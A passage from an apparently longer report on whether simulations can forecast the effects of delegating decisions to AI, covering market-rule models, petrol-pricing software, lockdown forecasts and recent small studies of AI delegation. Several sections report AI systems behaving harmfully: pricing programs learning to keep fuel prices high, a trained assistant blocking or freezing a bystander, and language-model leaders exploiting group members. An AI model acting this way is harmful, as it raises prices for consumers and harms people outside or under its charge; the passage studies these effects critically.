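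NASDAQ reported in June 2001 that the spread had fallen by 50.8%. From a starting spread of 7.8 cents, the largest fall that Loistl and colleagues forecast would have left it at 6.6 cents, compared with the actual 3.8 cents. Other causes can't explain much of the gap, since NASDAQ compared periods only weeks apart. GAO later found a 68% fall over a longer period, though that figure includes other influences.

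Loistl and colleagues published after the switch, so theirs wasn't a true advance forecast. Their error is still informative, because they evidently hadn't tuned the model to the new figures. The model had passed a test on the same kind of reform in the same market four years earlier, but it was wrong by a factor of at least three on the next step. One reason may be that its market makers adjusted their spreads by a fixed number of ticks at a time, so their adjustments shrank with the tick, whereas real market makers could cut their spreads by several cents at once.

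Failures like this are probably more common than the published record suggests, because modellers have little reason to write up forecasts that went wrong. The successes described here therefore can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts are right.

### Software that sets petrol prices

The second case is itself an example of delegation, since many petrol stations now use software to set prices that an owner or manager used to set. Economists worried that such software might learn to keep prices high without being told to. Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested this in work circulated in 2019 and published in 2020. They simulated competing firms that set prices using Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning.

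A Q-learning program keeps a score for each price it could choose in each situation, for example after a rival's price cut. The score estimates the total profit that will follow. After each choice, the program updates it:

new score = (1 − *a*) × old score + *a* × (profit now + *d* × best score in the next situation)

Here *a* sets how quickly the program learns and *d* how much it values future profit. The program mostly picks the price with the highest score and sometimes tries another. Because it counts future profit, it can learn not to undercut a rival that retaliates.

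Suppose, using invented figures, that two stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price. A station that undercuts earns €1,500 a day until its rival reacts, and then both earn €600 a day for a week. If the rival takes a day to react, the station that undercuts gains €500 and then loses €2,800. If the rival's software reacts within an hour, the gain is about €21, so faster reactions make a high price easier to sustain, even if the owners never speak to each other. In the simulations, the programs settled on prices and profits above the competitive level and punished a rival that cut its price.

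Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same thing at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available by mid-2017. They had every station's prices but didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within eight weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017.

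Stations that adopt the software may differ from the others in ways that also affect profits, such as a better manager. To get around this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's head office doesn't base its decision on one station's manager. They found that adoption raised a station's margin, the price minus the cost of crude oil and taxes, by about 12%. Stations with no competitor in their postcode gained nothing on average. If the software had raised margins mainly by predicting demand better, those stations should have gained too.

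The clearest evidence comes from places with exactly two stations. The average margin there rose by 3.4 cents a litre, or nearly 30%, when both stations adopted pricing programs, but didn't change when only one did. The increase adds about €1.70 before VAT to the price of a 50-litre tank. It began roughly a year after adoption, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn.

The estimated sizes of the two increases have changed slightly between versions of the study, but the pattern has held. The Queen's University working paper reports increases of 9% and 28%. In their 2021 version, Assad and colleagues again found higher margins only at stations with competitors. They published the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024.

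The outcome matches the simulation well, since margins rose where programs competed with each other, and only after a delay. But the evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because the researchers inferred the learning from the delay. They didn't know exactly how the commercial software worked, and one supplier's product used neural networks, which are much more complicated than a table of scores. Assad and colleagues also cite a model by Brown and MacKay in which pricing algorithms raise prices without collusion. Several stations may also have bought the same supplier's product, which could align their prices in a way that separately trained programs wouldn't.

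The simulations of Calvano and colleagues came before anyone had measured the effect, but they don't quite count as foresight either, because the German stations had adopted the software about two years before the simulations circulated. There was an earlier warning in computer science papers from 2006 to 2008, mentioned by Assad and colleagues, in which learning programs ended up cooperating. But those results depended on how the researchers had set up the programs, and cooperation wasn't always the most likely outcome. Economic theory was also divided, with some models predicting that better demand forecasts would make firms more tempted to undercut each other. A regulator in 2010 could have learned from this work that higher prices were possible, but not how likely they were or how much drivers would pay.

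The two-station markets are useful for studying delegation because margins rose only when both stations had delegated their pricing to software. An owner who tried the software while the rival still set prices by hand would have seen no rise in the market's margins.

### Britain's output in the spring of 2020

In the third case the researchers published a number before the official figure came out. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2020), in *Production networks and epidemic spreading*, released a model of the British economy in lockdown on 21 May 2020. They forecast that output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was 22.1%. Looking back, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, report that the median forecast by other institutions was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was 30%. (Their 2020 paper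 gave these as about 15% and 25%.)

The model represents each of 55 industries as one firm and the whole population as one household, so it is much coarser than the Austrian model, which has millions of agents. On each simulated day, every firm hires or fires staff, orders supplies, and produces as much as its staff and stocks allow. A firm that can't meet all its orders divides what it has among its customers in proportion to their demand. Closing one industry can therefore halt others that need its products, and laid-off workers buy less.

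The result depends heavily on what the model assumes will happen when an industry runs out of an input. One standard assumption is that production needs all of its inputs in fixed proportions. Steelmakers buy restaurant meals for staff canteens and clients, so closing restaurants would stop steel production. Another is that any input can replace any other, so a steelmaker short of iron could make up for it by buying more restaurant meals. Pichler and colleagues instead had analysts rate whether each industry could continue for two months without each of its inputs. Only a lack of essential inputs could then stop production. With the fixed-proportions assumption, the model predicted that output would fall by about 70% over six months of lockdown.

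An error of 0.6 points in the aggregate is excellent, but the average error for individual industries was about 14 percentage points, so mistakes in opposite directions must have cancelled out. The model did badly on car manufacturing and air travel. It also assumed that people would use more health care during the lockdown, when they used less. In the 2021 paper, the team found that several combinations of a severe shock and a flexible economy, or a milder shock and a rigid one, gave about the right total, which is another case of equifinality.

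The model also did not predict the change itself. The researchers gave it the lockdown as an input, along with estimates of which staff could work from home and which purchases people would avoid. They took the purchase estimates from a 2006 American study of what a pandemic might do. They also assumed that all limits on supply would end on 23 May, but the government lifted them gradually. By 21 May more than half of the quarter had passed, although the official figures available then went only as far as March.

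*Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2022) describes its model as a useful tool for evaluating policies in real time. The forecast of total output isn't enough to support that claim. The 2020 paper compared policies, forecasting output at 74% of its former level after another month of lockdown, 76% if manufacturing and construction reopened, 82% if everything reopened except businesses that serve consumers in person, and 84% if everything reopened. The government needed these conditional forecasts, but Britain took only one path, so the predicted differences between policies can't be checked.

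### Why a good backtest doesn't carry over

A model can do well in a backtest by describing how things worked during the test period. In the backtests on the Austrian economy and consumer confidence surveys, much of the accuracy came from the fact that the next figure is usually close to the last one. A structural change can alter such patterns.

The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976. It starts from the premise that people choose what to do partly in response to the rules they live under, so a model fitted to their past behaviour depends on those rules. In the appeals example, suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims a year and 200 people appeal. A modeller would fit an appeal rate of 20%. But the rate is that low partly because an appeal takes months, and some people with a good case don't think it is worth the trouble.

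The second premise is that the action under study changes the rules. When an office delegates its routine appeals to AI, an answer arrives in days. The conclusion is that the fitted number may no longer hold. If half of the refused claimants now appeal, the office gets 500 appeals a year rather than the 200 the model predicts. Suppose 15% of appeals are too difficult for the AI and go to a caseworker. The model would predict 30 of these a year, and the office would get 75. The modeller might conclude that the office could manage with fewer caseworkers, when it needed more. A perfect backtest wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because in every year of the data an appeal took months.

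The conclusion is only that behaviour may change. Some numbers, such as the amount of steel in a car or the age at which staff can retire, depend little on the rules, and a model built from them can stay accurate through quite a large reform. The critique is most serious for numbers that sum up a choice, and a simulation of delegation contains many of these, such as the thresholds at which the offices delegate. An office's threshold may fall after a court approves one AI decision and rise again after a scandal.

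How a modeller gets the numbers also matters. Pichler and colleagues asked people who knew the industries how factories would cope without supplies, rather than estimating this from past data, because British factories had hardly ever faced such a situation. By contrast, the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, describes a statistical forecasting method that widened its margins of error for the pandemic but kept the modelled structure of the economy the same. The model behind it failed to predict how quickly unemployment would fall after the start of the pandemic.

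### Agents that adapt, and what they can't think of

Builders of agent-based models have a good reply to Lucas because their agents can learn. His argument applies to a model whose agents keep behaving as they did in the data. A modeller can instead change the tick size or the waiting time, let the agents try strategies under the new rule, and see where they settle. Darley and Outkin did this with their learning market makers, and so did Calvano and colleagues, whose programs started with no pricing habits fitted to data.

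The reply holds only for the choices the modeller lets the agents make. They can find a better spread if the program lets them choose the spread, but they can't set up a rival exchange, lobby the regulator or leave the industry unless someone has written in those options. Outkin raises this problem in the 2019 slides, noting that people may quit the game, change its unwritten rules or become its designers by opening their own trading venues. A simulated benefits office might likewise learn how many appeals to delegate, but it couldn't merge with the next town's office or persuade parliament to abolish the right of appeal if the program left those options out.

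The learning method is also an assumption. The researcher has to decide how quickly an office learns, what it counts as success and whether it copies its neighbours, and these may change after the reform. Adaptive agents therefore weaken the critique but don't remove it. Pricing software is an unusually favourable case because the real decision-maker is a program, so a researcher can run a similar program in the simulation, which isn't possible with a caseworker.

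INET Oxford, the institute where Farmer directs research on complexity economics, presents the British forecast as evidence that these models are maturing. It also describes work by Akash Agrawal and colleagues on the "simulation-to-reality gap", the mismatch between any model and the world. They look for policies that still perform well when the model is somewhat wrong. This helps policymakers choose between options, but it requires some idea of how wrong the model might be, which is hard to know after a structural change.

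### Language models have read about the old world

Language models avoid part of the problem. A modeller can tell a simulated benefits officer that an AI now decides routine appeals, and the language model will respond without anyone having fitted a parameter to the new situation. It can also suggest options the modeller hadn't considered, such as merging offices.

A language model's responses still come from text that people wrote before the change. That text includes many accounts by caseworkers who learned the job on routine files, but none by a generation of caseworkers who never decided one. If the model simulates a member of that generation in 2035, it may give the persona a confidence or professional pride that such people wouldn't have. The model was also trained on many predictions about AI and jobs, so its personas may follow those predictions rather than behave as people would.

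Researchers need events that a language model hasn't read about to test it fairly, as the earlier advice on leakage explains. But to simulate life after a structural change, they would like a model that has read a lot about it. There won't be enough text on how offices work after ten years of delegation until those ten years have passed. Modellers can narrow the gap a little by putting early adopters' experience into the prompt, but those offices delegated while most others still had staff who could help.

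### What the successes have in common

The cases that came out well are alike in ways that make them easier than the appeals offices.

| Case | Rules | What the participants want | Outcome forecast | Time until someone could check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASDAQ | Written trading rules that a program can copy | Trading profit, visible in detailed records | Behaviour and volume in a single market | Weeks to a few years |
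| Petrol stations | Each station sets prices that its rivals can see | Profit per litre | Prices above the competitive level | About a year after adoption |
| British lockdown | Known closures, entered by the researchers | Mattered little, because shortages of staff, supplies and customers limited output | Total output in one quarter | Under three months |
| Appeals offices | Laws on appeals, but much freedom over staffing and training | Speed, low costs, legal safety and good staff, in unknown proportions | Share of offices that could work without AI | Ten years or more |

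Clear rules help because the modeller doesn't have to guess what participants can do. A market maker can raise or lower a quote, but an appeals office can respond to delegation by retraining staff, freezing recruitment, sharing experts with the next county or doing nothing. Measured incentives help because the simulated agents then learn to pursue the same thing as the real ones. Profit per litre is a single number, but an office manager who accepts slower decisions to train new staff is weighing speed against training, with no common unit for comparing them.

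The predicted outcome was also narrow, which matters just as much. "Parasites will do better" concerns one kind of behaviour, and people could look for it within months. It is hard to observe, even today, whether an office could still decide appeals without AI, because nobody has to find out as long as the AI works. A ministry would have to switch it off for a week in a sample of offices and count how many files the staff completed.

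Part of the appeals question resembles the successful cases. If the ministry publishes a monthly table of processing times, offices can compete on a visible number, as petrol stations do on their posted prices. A simulation might forecast reasonably well whether the table would push slow offices to delegate, and the ministry could check the forecast within a year or two. The loss of skilled caseworkers would come later, and none of the market or lockdown cases tests whether a simulation could foresee it.

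## What have simulations of delegation to AI found?

A simulation of any delegation to AI can include the kind of program that actually makes the decisions, an advantage modellers also had with petrol-pricing software. Researchers have started to build small simulations of this sort, in which factories forecast their sales, commuters choose between two roads, or an assistant moves boxes out of somebody's way. Each isolates one way delegation could hurt people who never chose it, or even those who did.

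### Better forecasts and slower growth

Catullo, Gallegati and Russo (2022), in *Forecasting in a complex environment*, studied an economy in which every firm lets software forecast its sales. Their agent-based model has households, firms, banks, a government and a central bank, but no foreign trade, and firms need only labour to produce. The researchers set the parameters so that the model's totals resembled eurozone averages.

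In the version without software, a firm that sold at least as much as it planned raises its price and its sales plan, each by a random percentage up to a fixed limit. A firm that sold less lowers both in the same way. The software changes only what a firm does after missing its plan. If the software forecasts growth, the firm leaves its price and plan alone, and if it forecasts a decline, the firm cuts them by up to twice the limit. Suppose the limit is 4% and a bakery planned to sell 100 loaves but sold 97. Its next plan would be between 96 and 100 loaves without software, and 100 with software that forecasts growth.

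The forecast covers only whether sales will rise or fall. The researchers compared a naive rule that repeats the last direction, an autoregressive model, and a genetic algorithm, which tries out many rules, keeps those that predict well and varies them. The last two methods use inflation, unemployment and the firm's own sales. All firms in a run used the same method, and the researchers ran each version 100 times.

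The genetic algorithm forecast best. Firms that used it or the autoregressive model earned higher profits than firms without software, but wages made up a smaller share of income and the economy grew more slowly in the long run. The simulated economy tends to grow, so accurate forecasts stop firms from cutting back after one bad period. They produce more and borrow more to do it. The extra debt bankrupts slightly more of them, and the survivors have larger market shares, which lets them charge more above cost. This raises profits and lowers the wage share. Workers spend more of their income than owners do, so demand weakens. If workers spend 90 cents of each euro and owners spend 40, for example, moving €2 from wages to profits reduces total spending by €1. Firms in the model also spend a fixed share of their sales on research, so weaker sales mean fewer inventions and slower productivity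 growth.

The shift in income is small, with the wage share staying between roughly 89% and 91% in every version in Catullo and colleagues' charts. But the slower growth adds up over hundreds of periods. The extra debt also makes the economy more fragile, so tighter limits on bank lending hurt output more when firms have accurate forecasts.

In the argument for gradual disempowerment, labour's share of output is a sign of how much an economy depends on people. In this model the share falls although no firm replaces any workers, so delegation could weaken workers' position even while they keep their jobs. But the researchers point out that this result depends heavily on the model leaving out foreign trade. In an open economy, lower wages could raise exports and make up for some of the lost demand. The effect also doesn't require a machine. The researchers compare the algorithm to the reasoning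 of managers, and a better sales department would have had the same effect.

Firms don't always gain from adopting more sophisticated methods. Catullo and colleagues describe a 2017 model by Dosi and colleagues in which firms that adopted a sophisticated statistical method forecast worse than before, and the economy also did worse. In the model discussed above, the economy did worse too, but the firms became richer.

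### When checking stops paying

Firms in that model only use a forecast. People who use AI to write reports or decide cases must also choose how carefully to check its work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) analyses this choice with game theory rather than a simulation. At one extreme, people challenge the AI's claims and accept a conclusion only once they can justify it themselves. At the other, they accept the output unless an error is obvious. In between, they may check everything before use, or check only when the stakes are high.

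Hila's users move between these habits depending on how much they trust the AI, how noticeable its errors are and how much effort checking takes. Users who mainly want to get a lot done and trust the AI from the start tend to end up accepting nearly everything, because fluent answers hide the errors that would have made them more careful. Cautious users may start by checking everything and later check only what matters.

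The collective problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone does better if all check than if nobody does, but each person does best by skipping the checks while others keep checking. A person who checks when nobody else does fares worst. Hila ranks these payoffs but gives no numbers for them.

The paper also gives a formula for what a person gains from a way of working, adapted from Brian Arthur's economic theory of lock-in:

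gain = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *r* × *n*

*P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *n* is the number of people who work that way. The last term is the benefit of doing what others do, such as shared tools and habits. Hila extends Arthur's theory with the claim that *P* falls once too many people delegate, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the results.

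Numbers make it easier to see when this becomes a trap. Suppose an appeals office that checks the AI's decisions gets a quality of 90 for two units of effort. An office that accepts them unchecked gets the same quality for one unit while the others still check, but quality falls to 30 once all offices accept. Let *n* be the share of offices that work the same way, and *r* be 20. Applying the formula to both ways of working gives this office the following gains:

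| This office | All other offices check | All other offices accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks | 65 | 45 |
| Accepts | 90 | 50 |

Each office gains by skipping the checks, whatever the others do, so they all end up with 50 when they could have had 65. Hila calls this delegation lock-in.

With the other numbers unchanged, the trap exists only if quality ends up between 25 and 45. If quality fell to 60 instead of 30, every office would get 80 by accepting, which is better than 65, so the offices would have no reason to regret the change, though the claimants might. If it fell to 20, accepting would bring only 40, and an office could do better by being the only one to go back to checking. A loss of skill widens the range. If checking takes three units of effort because the experienced caseworkers have left, an office that goes back to checking alone gets only 30, so offices stay locked in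 even if quality drops almost to 10.

Hila doesn't claim that lock-in is inevitable. A minority that cares about accuracy may keep checking, especially where colleagues talk openly about how they use AI. Institutions can also change the payoffs through audits, penalties and rules about disclosing where a result came from. All three outcomes seem plausible, but without measured payoffs the paper can't estimate how likely each is, so, like the threshold model, it shows only what could happen.

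### The person next to the user

The users in Hila's dilemma all choose how to use AI, but AI may also affect people who don't use it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this possibility in a set of five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander walk towards goal squares, earn a point when they arrive and then get a new goal. An AI assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, with no reward or penalty for what happens to the bystander.

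To measure the harm, the researchers use empowerment, which is how much a person's actions influence what happens next. They calculate it as

*E* = *I*(actions over the next three steps; situation after three steps)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. Suppose a bystander is equally likely to take any of eight routes, and each leads to a different square. Knowing the route then settles which of eight squares the bystander reaches, which is worth 3 bits. If a box blocks the way so that four routes end on one square and four on another, empowerment falls to 1 bit. A bystander stuck in a corner has none, because every route ends in the same place. The researchers average this over the walk and compare it with a world in which the assistant acts at random. If the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant, they count it as disempowerment.

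They generated 100 grids for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained each kind with two different objectives. One was to increase the user's empowerment, and the other was to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
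| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes harmed the bystander by staying on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In one grid, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the bystander there because the user never needed that corner. The assistant that could freeze people did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring version treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to infer.

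More power therefore didn't always do more harm. For the assistant that could freeze people, the objective made a difference of 69 percentage points, while for the two weakest assistants its effect could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tried an objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's. They looked at 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and the new objective helped in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the users reached fewer goals.

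Yang and colleagues call disempowerment a general phenomenon and connect it to gradual disempowerment in society, but their grids can't support claims that broad. They count any loss as disempowerment, however small. If they did so without a test for chance, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would score about 50%. Most of the figures in the table are near that level, and the 27% and 31% would suggest that those assistants helped bystanders more often than they harmed them. Only the 96% clearly shows a harmful tendency. The last row is also harder to interpret because it uses a random assistant for comparison. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so for no reason, so it is easy to look better than one.

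The simulated bystander never adapts either. It keeps walking towards a blocked goal, whereas a person would complain, ask the user to move the assistant or go somewhere else. The researchers acknowledge this and designed the bystander this way to keep the first test simple.

The measure also depends on what people actually do. An office that could decide appeals by hand but never does would score close to zero on that choice, like an office that has lost the ability. A ministry would want to distinguish the two, and it could do so with an older definition of empowerment, which takes the maximum over everything a person could do.

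### Fifty drivers and one warning

Most AI assistants are copies of a few models, so one message can push thousands of them in the same direction. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, with 50 commuters who choose between two identical roads every day. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of commuters on that road. If they split evenly, every trip takes 60 minutes, and if nearly all take the same road, their trips take almost 100.

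Each commuter was a separate request to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the rules, the commuter's own roads and travel times over the past five days, and a daily message. The researchers compared four messages, with ten runs of 60 rounds for each.

| Daily message | Agents who chose the road that was emptier the day before | Average trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
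| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 minutes |
| The name of the road that was emptier | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers will see it and switch | 4% | 95 minutes |

With no message, almost all the agents switched to the road that had been emptier, which made it the crowded one, and the next day they switched back. With the warning, nearly every agent avoided the emptier road because the others were supposedly about to take it, so it stayed nearly empty. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes and could have cut that to 26 by switching alone, but hardly any switched, even after 100 rounds.

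The costs of these two herds are almost the same, and Ezaki and colleagues show why with a formula that holds for any kind of driver:

average trip = 60 + 160 × [(*f* − ½)² + variance of *f*]

Here *f* is the share of drivers who choose the road that was emptier the day before. Its mean goes in the first term, and the variance measures how much it changes from day to day. Means of 96% and 4% are both 46 percentage points from one half, and both add about 34 minutes. The added time comes from the agents responding alike, and it matters little which way they lean.

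The formula also explains why warning a few agents shortens trips but warning most of them lengthens trips. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when all the agents saw the travel times. It fell to 65 minutes when five agents received the warning instead of the travel times, but rose to 80 with 15 warned agents and 95 with all 20. Agents who see the travel times choose the emptier road about 70% of the time, which is slightly too often, and warned agents almost never choose it. A group in which roughly 70% see the travel times and 30% are warned therefore splits almost evenly between the two roads.

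The effect depended on the model, its settings and the wording of the warning. Claude Haiku and Gemini also became less willing to take the recommended road after the warning, but they didn't lock onto one road. GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode on didn't meet the researchers' full criterion for a stuck population either. With one alternative wording of the warning, trips averaged 83 minutes instead of 95. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning lowered the average only to 86, so most agents didn't use the other road even with clear evidence that it was faster.

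The researchers then put people in the same game. Twelve groups of 20 people stayed near an even split between the roads, whether they saw the travel times or the tip with the warning. In another 24 groups, 240 people shared the roads with AI agents. The more agents a group contained, the more uneven the traffic became, and the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

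The average across such a group is 71 minutes. A traffic office that looked only at this figure would see moderate congestion and miss that the people who drove themselves arrived more than half an hour earlier than those who had an agent choose. In the grids, the assistant helped its user and harmed the bystander, whereas on the roads delegation harmed the people who used agents and helped those who didn't.

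### A sample of the AI, a guess about the people

Ezaki and colleagues also ran the road experiment with rule-based agents, a standard way of modelling drivers. These agents learn from experience and usually choose the road they expect to be faster. The researchers measured imbalance as the average distance of a road's share of drivers from one half, which can range from 0 to 0.5. Telling the GPT agents the previous day's travel times lowered imbalance from 0.48 to 0.23, but giving the rule-based agents the same information raised it from 0.06 to 0.44. A modeller who had used the rule-based agents to represent AI drivers would therefore have got the direction of the effect wrong. They also couldn't have tested the warning, because the rule-based agents can't read text.

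When a language model stands in for a commuter in a simulation of people, researchers have to show that it behaves as people do. If commuters really let that model choose their road, the simulation contains the same model that makes the real decisions. Its odd reaction to a warning would then occur in real traffic too, and a simulation that removed it would be less accurate. Sensitivity to wording, which made simulated people unreliable, is likewise something to measure in a simulation of AI agents.

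A sample still has to come from the right population. In their main runs, Ezaki and colleagues used a single version of one model, with a short prompt and a memory of five days. A real navigation assistant would probably have live maps and longer instructions, and its maker might replace the model every few months. For the appeals offices, a modeller would need the assistant the offices buy, with the instructions they give it. The modeller could run it on a few thousand old case files and count how often it errs, and how often all its copies make the same error on the same file. This would require no persona and no guesses about how the assistant thinks.

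Modelers have to guess how the people and institutions around the assistant will respond, and those responses determine whether a bad pattern lasts. An experiment can show how drivers react to AI traffic in a game, but the researchers fixed the number of AI players, so no driver could take the wheel back after a week of 80-minute trips. On real roads, some would, and the company might reword the warning or the city might set a toll. A test on old files can't show whether an office would stop training caseworkers after a good year with the AI, or how a ministry would react to a scandal.

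### Agents that choose a leader

In some simulations, every participant is an AI agent. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) studied agents that hand their decisions to another agent, who leads the group. Members share a fixed cost, so joining saves money. But the leader can exploit them, and their only protection is that they may leave if they notice.

The researchers show that this protection weakens as the group grows. If a fixed cost of 12 is shared by three members, losing one raises the leader's own share from 4 to 6. With ten members, losing one raises it only from 1.20 to 1.33. A leader who can gain more than that by cheating a member has little reason to hold back. Members can exert enough pressure through the threat of leaving only if the group size *m* satisfies

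*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ*^*L* / [*d*(1 − *δ*^*L*)]

where *κ* is the shared cost, *α* the chance that an exploited member leaves, *d* the leader's gain from exploiting one member per round, *δ* the chance that the game goes on after each round, and *L* the number of rounds for which members must stay. With a cost of 12, a gain of 1, a 50% chance of leaving and a 90% chance of another round, the limit is seven members if they can leave after every round. If they must commit for three rounds, it falls to four.

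The drawback of binding delegation in this model is therefore that it gives the leader more time to profit before anyone can react. The formula describes incentives, and larger groups can survive if members tolerate some exploitation or if audits and reputation also restrain the leader.

In ten simulations of 30 AI agents, several competing groups repeatedly formed, but they didn't last. Agents moved to large groups to save costs, the leaders of those groups exploited them, and members then left and new groups appeared. The researchers also put two OpenAI models, the smaller GPT-6 Luna and the larger GPT-6 Sol, in identical situations. Both were about equally willing to lead, but Sol more often started to exploit members.

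The evidence from people concerns human leaders. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamman and others in which groups voluntarily let elected members decide about shared goods and could replace those who did badly. They also cite a study of Chilean fishers, who often formed one large group when monitoring was cheap and many small ones when there was none. This fits the idea that people accept larger groups when they can monitor them, but it doesn't show how they would treat an AI leader.

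### Where the models agree and disagree

Different people built these models for different purposes, so a finding that appears in several of them deserves some attention, although all the builders were looking for this kind of problem.

| Study | What decides in place of people | Who bears the cost | How people enter the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catullo and colleagues | Simple forecasting algorithms | Workers, through a lower wage share and slower growth | Written rules |
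| Hila | An AI whose work users may or may not check | Everyone, once most people stop checking | Assumed payoffs |
| Yang and colleagues | A small assistant trained for each grid | The bystander | Simulated walkers |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Language-model agents | In mixed groups, mostly those whose road an agent chooses | 480 participants |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Language-model agents | The members whom a leader exploits | Not at all |

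The most consistent finding is that delegating to AI can benefit individuals while harming others or the group as a whole. Firms earn more while the economy slows, an office saves effort while standards fall, and a user reaches more goals while somebody else can't move. German petrol stations are a real example, since their owners earned more from pricing software at drivers' expense. Small details of what the AI is told or rewarded for also made a large difference. One sentence added half an hour to a commute, and a change of objective raised the rate of disempowerment from 27% to 96%. Forecasters therefore need to know what offices will ask the AI to do, which may matter as much as how many offices delegate.

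There is much less agreement on whether better AI makes things worse, and the results don't support a general rule that risks grow or shrink with capability. Greater accuracy did harm in the model of the economy, and the larger GPT-6 model exploited its members more. But the most powerful assistant in the grids did either the least or the most damage, depending on its objective, and the reasoning mode made the road agents less likely to get stuck.

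Bad patterns also last for different reasons in different models, which affects what could end them. In Hila's dilemma, nobody gains by being the only one to check, so careful people are stuck until a rule or an agreement changes everyone's behavior at once. In the road model, any driver on the crowded side would gain by leaving it, but the agents stayed because they misjudged each other. A better agent or a differently worded message could break up the jam without any agreement.

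Only the road experiment tested its central result on people playing the same game, and the result didn't hold for them. People spread out after the same warning that made the AI agents crowd together, and they took advantage of the agents when the two groups shared the roads. If a language model had also played the human drivers, the researchers would probably have concluded that the warning was dangerous for everybody.

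## Can a simulation isolate the effect of one delegation?

Most simulations of delegation compare whole populations, such as a group of commuters who all let an AI choose their road and a group who all choose for themselves. The assistant in the appeals example needs to estimate the effect of a single delegation. One office has asked it to take over routine appeals, and the other 9,999 offices will decide for themselves. A modeller can run the simulated country with and without this delegation, then calculate the difference in the share of the 10,000 offices that have delegated by the end of each run. That share is easier to count than the share that could still manage without AI.

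### Usually one office, very rarely 6,000 more

When one of 10,000 offices delegates, it adds 0.0001 to the share that have delegated. Any further increase has to come from other offices that react. In the threshold model, one more delegation can set off many others if the count has stalled just short of the number they are waiting for. Suppose 6,000 offices are waiting for the same number, and this delegation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one that reaches it. The expected number of further delegations is then 6,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.6. Including the first office, the expected increase is 1.6 offices, or 0.00016 of the total.

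In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the delegation changes one office, and in the remaining case it changes 6,001. The average effect is 1.6 offices, which no single run will ever show. The average still matters, just as a fire insurer has to charge for fires that most houses never have.

The chance that this office's delegation lands exactly on the trigger is 1 in 10,000 because the modeller doesn't know the trigger and treats every number from 1 to 10,000 as equally likely. If the modeller learned that the trigger lay between 2,001 and 3,000, and that 2,400 other offices had delegated without setting it off, only 600 numbers would be left. The chance would rise to 1 in 600 and the expected effect to 11 offices. If only 1,500 other offices ever delegated, knowing that the trigger lay in that range would reduce the expected effect to one office, because this office's delegation could not set it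 off.

Nobody can look up the trigger, because it depends on offices that have not yet delegated. A modeller can learn something about those that have, since an office that delegated after 300 others must have had a threshold of 300 or less. A survey could ask the remaining offices for their thresholds, but one accurate to two percentage points leaves a range of 400 offices, and the answer depends on a single office.

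Under Macy and Evtushenko's probabilistic rule, one more delegation elsewhere would raise an office's 50% chance of delegating this month to 50.05%. The effect would then consist of tiny changes at many offices rather than one rare jump, so a modeller would need far fewer runs to measure it.

### How many runs it takes to see 0.00016

Suppose chance alone gives the final share a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, or 200 offices. The effect the simulation has to detect is 1/125 of that.

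Averaging many runs reduces the noise. If the variance of one run is *σ*², the average of *n* runs has a variance of *σ*²/*n*, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2*σ*²/*n*. Its standard error is the square root of that. Under the usual 5% significance rule, the modeller accepts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone does so one time in twenty. For an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The effect must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives

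*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / effect²

With a variance of 0.0004 and an effect of 0.00016, *n* is 245,000, so the comparison needs 490,000 runs, half with the delegation and half without. At one minute per run, a single processor would take 340 days. If each run made as many requests to a language model as the Chicago simulation did, the total would be about 135 billion.

Even this estimate is too optimistic, because the modeller already knows that the office itself will delegate. The simulation only needs to detect the 0.6 of an office that follows, or 0.00006 of the total, which takes about 1.7 million runs per arm. The assumed noise is also modest for a country where delegation can tip. If the 6,000 offices tipped on their own in half of all runs, the standard deviation would be 0.3, and detecting even the larger effect of 0.00016 would take 55 million runs per arm.

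### Why starting from the same seed is not enough

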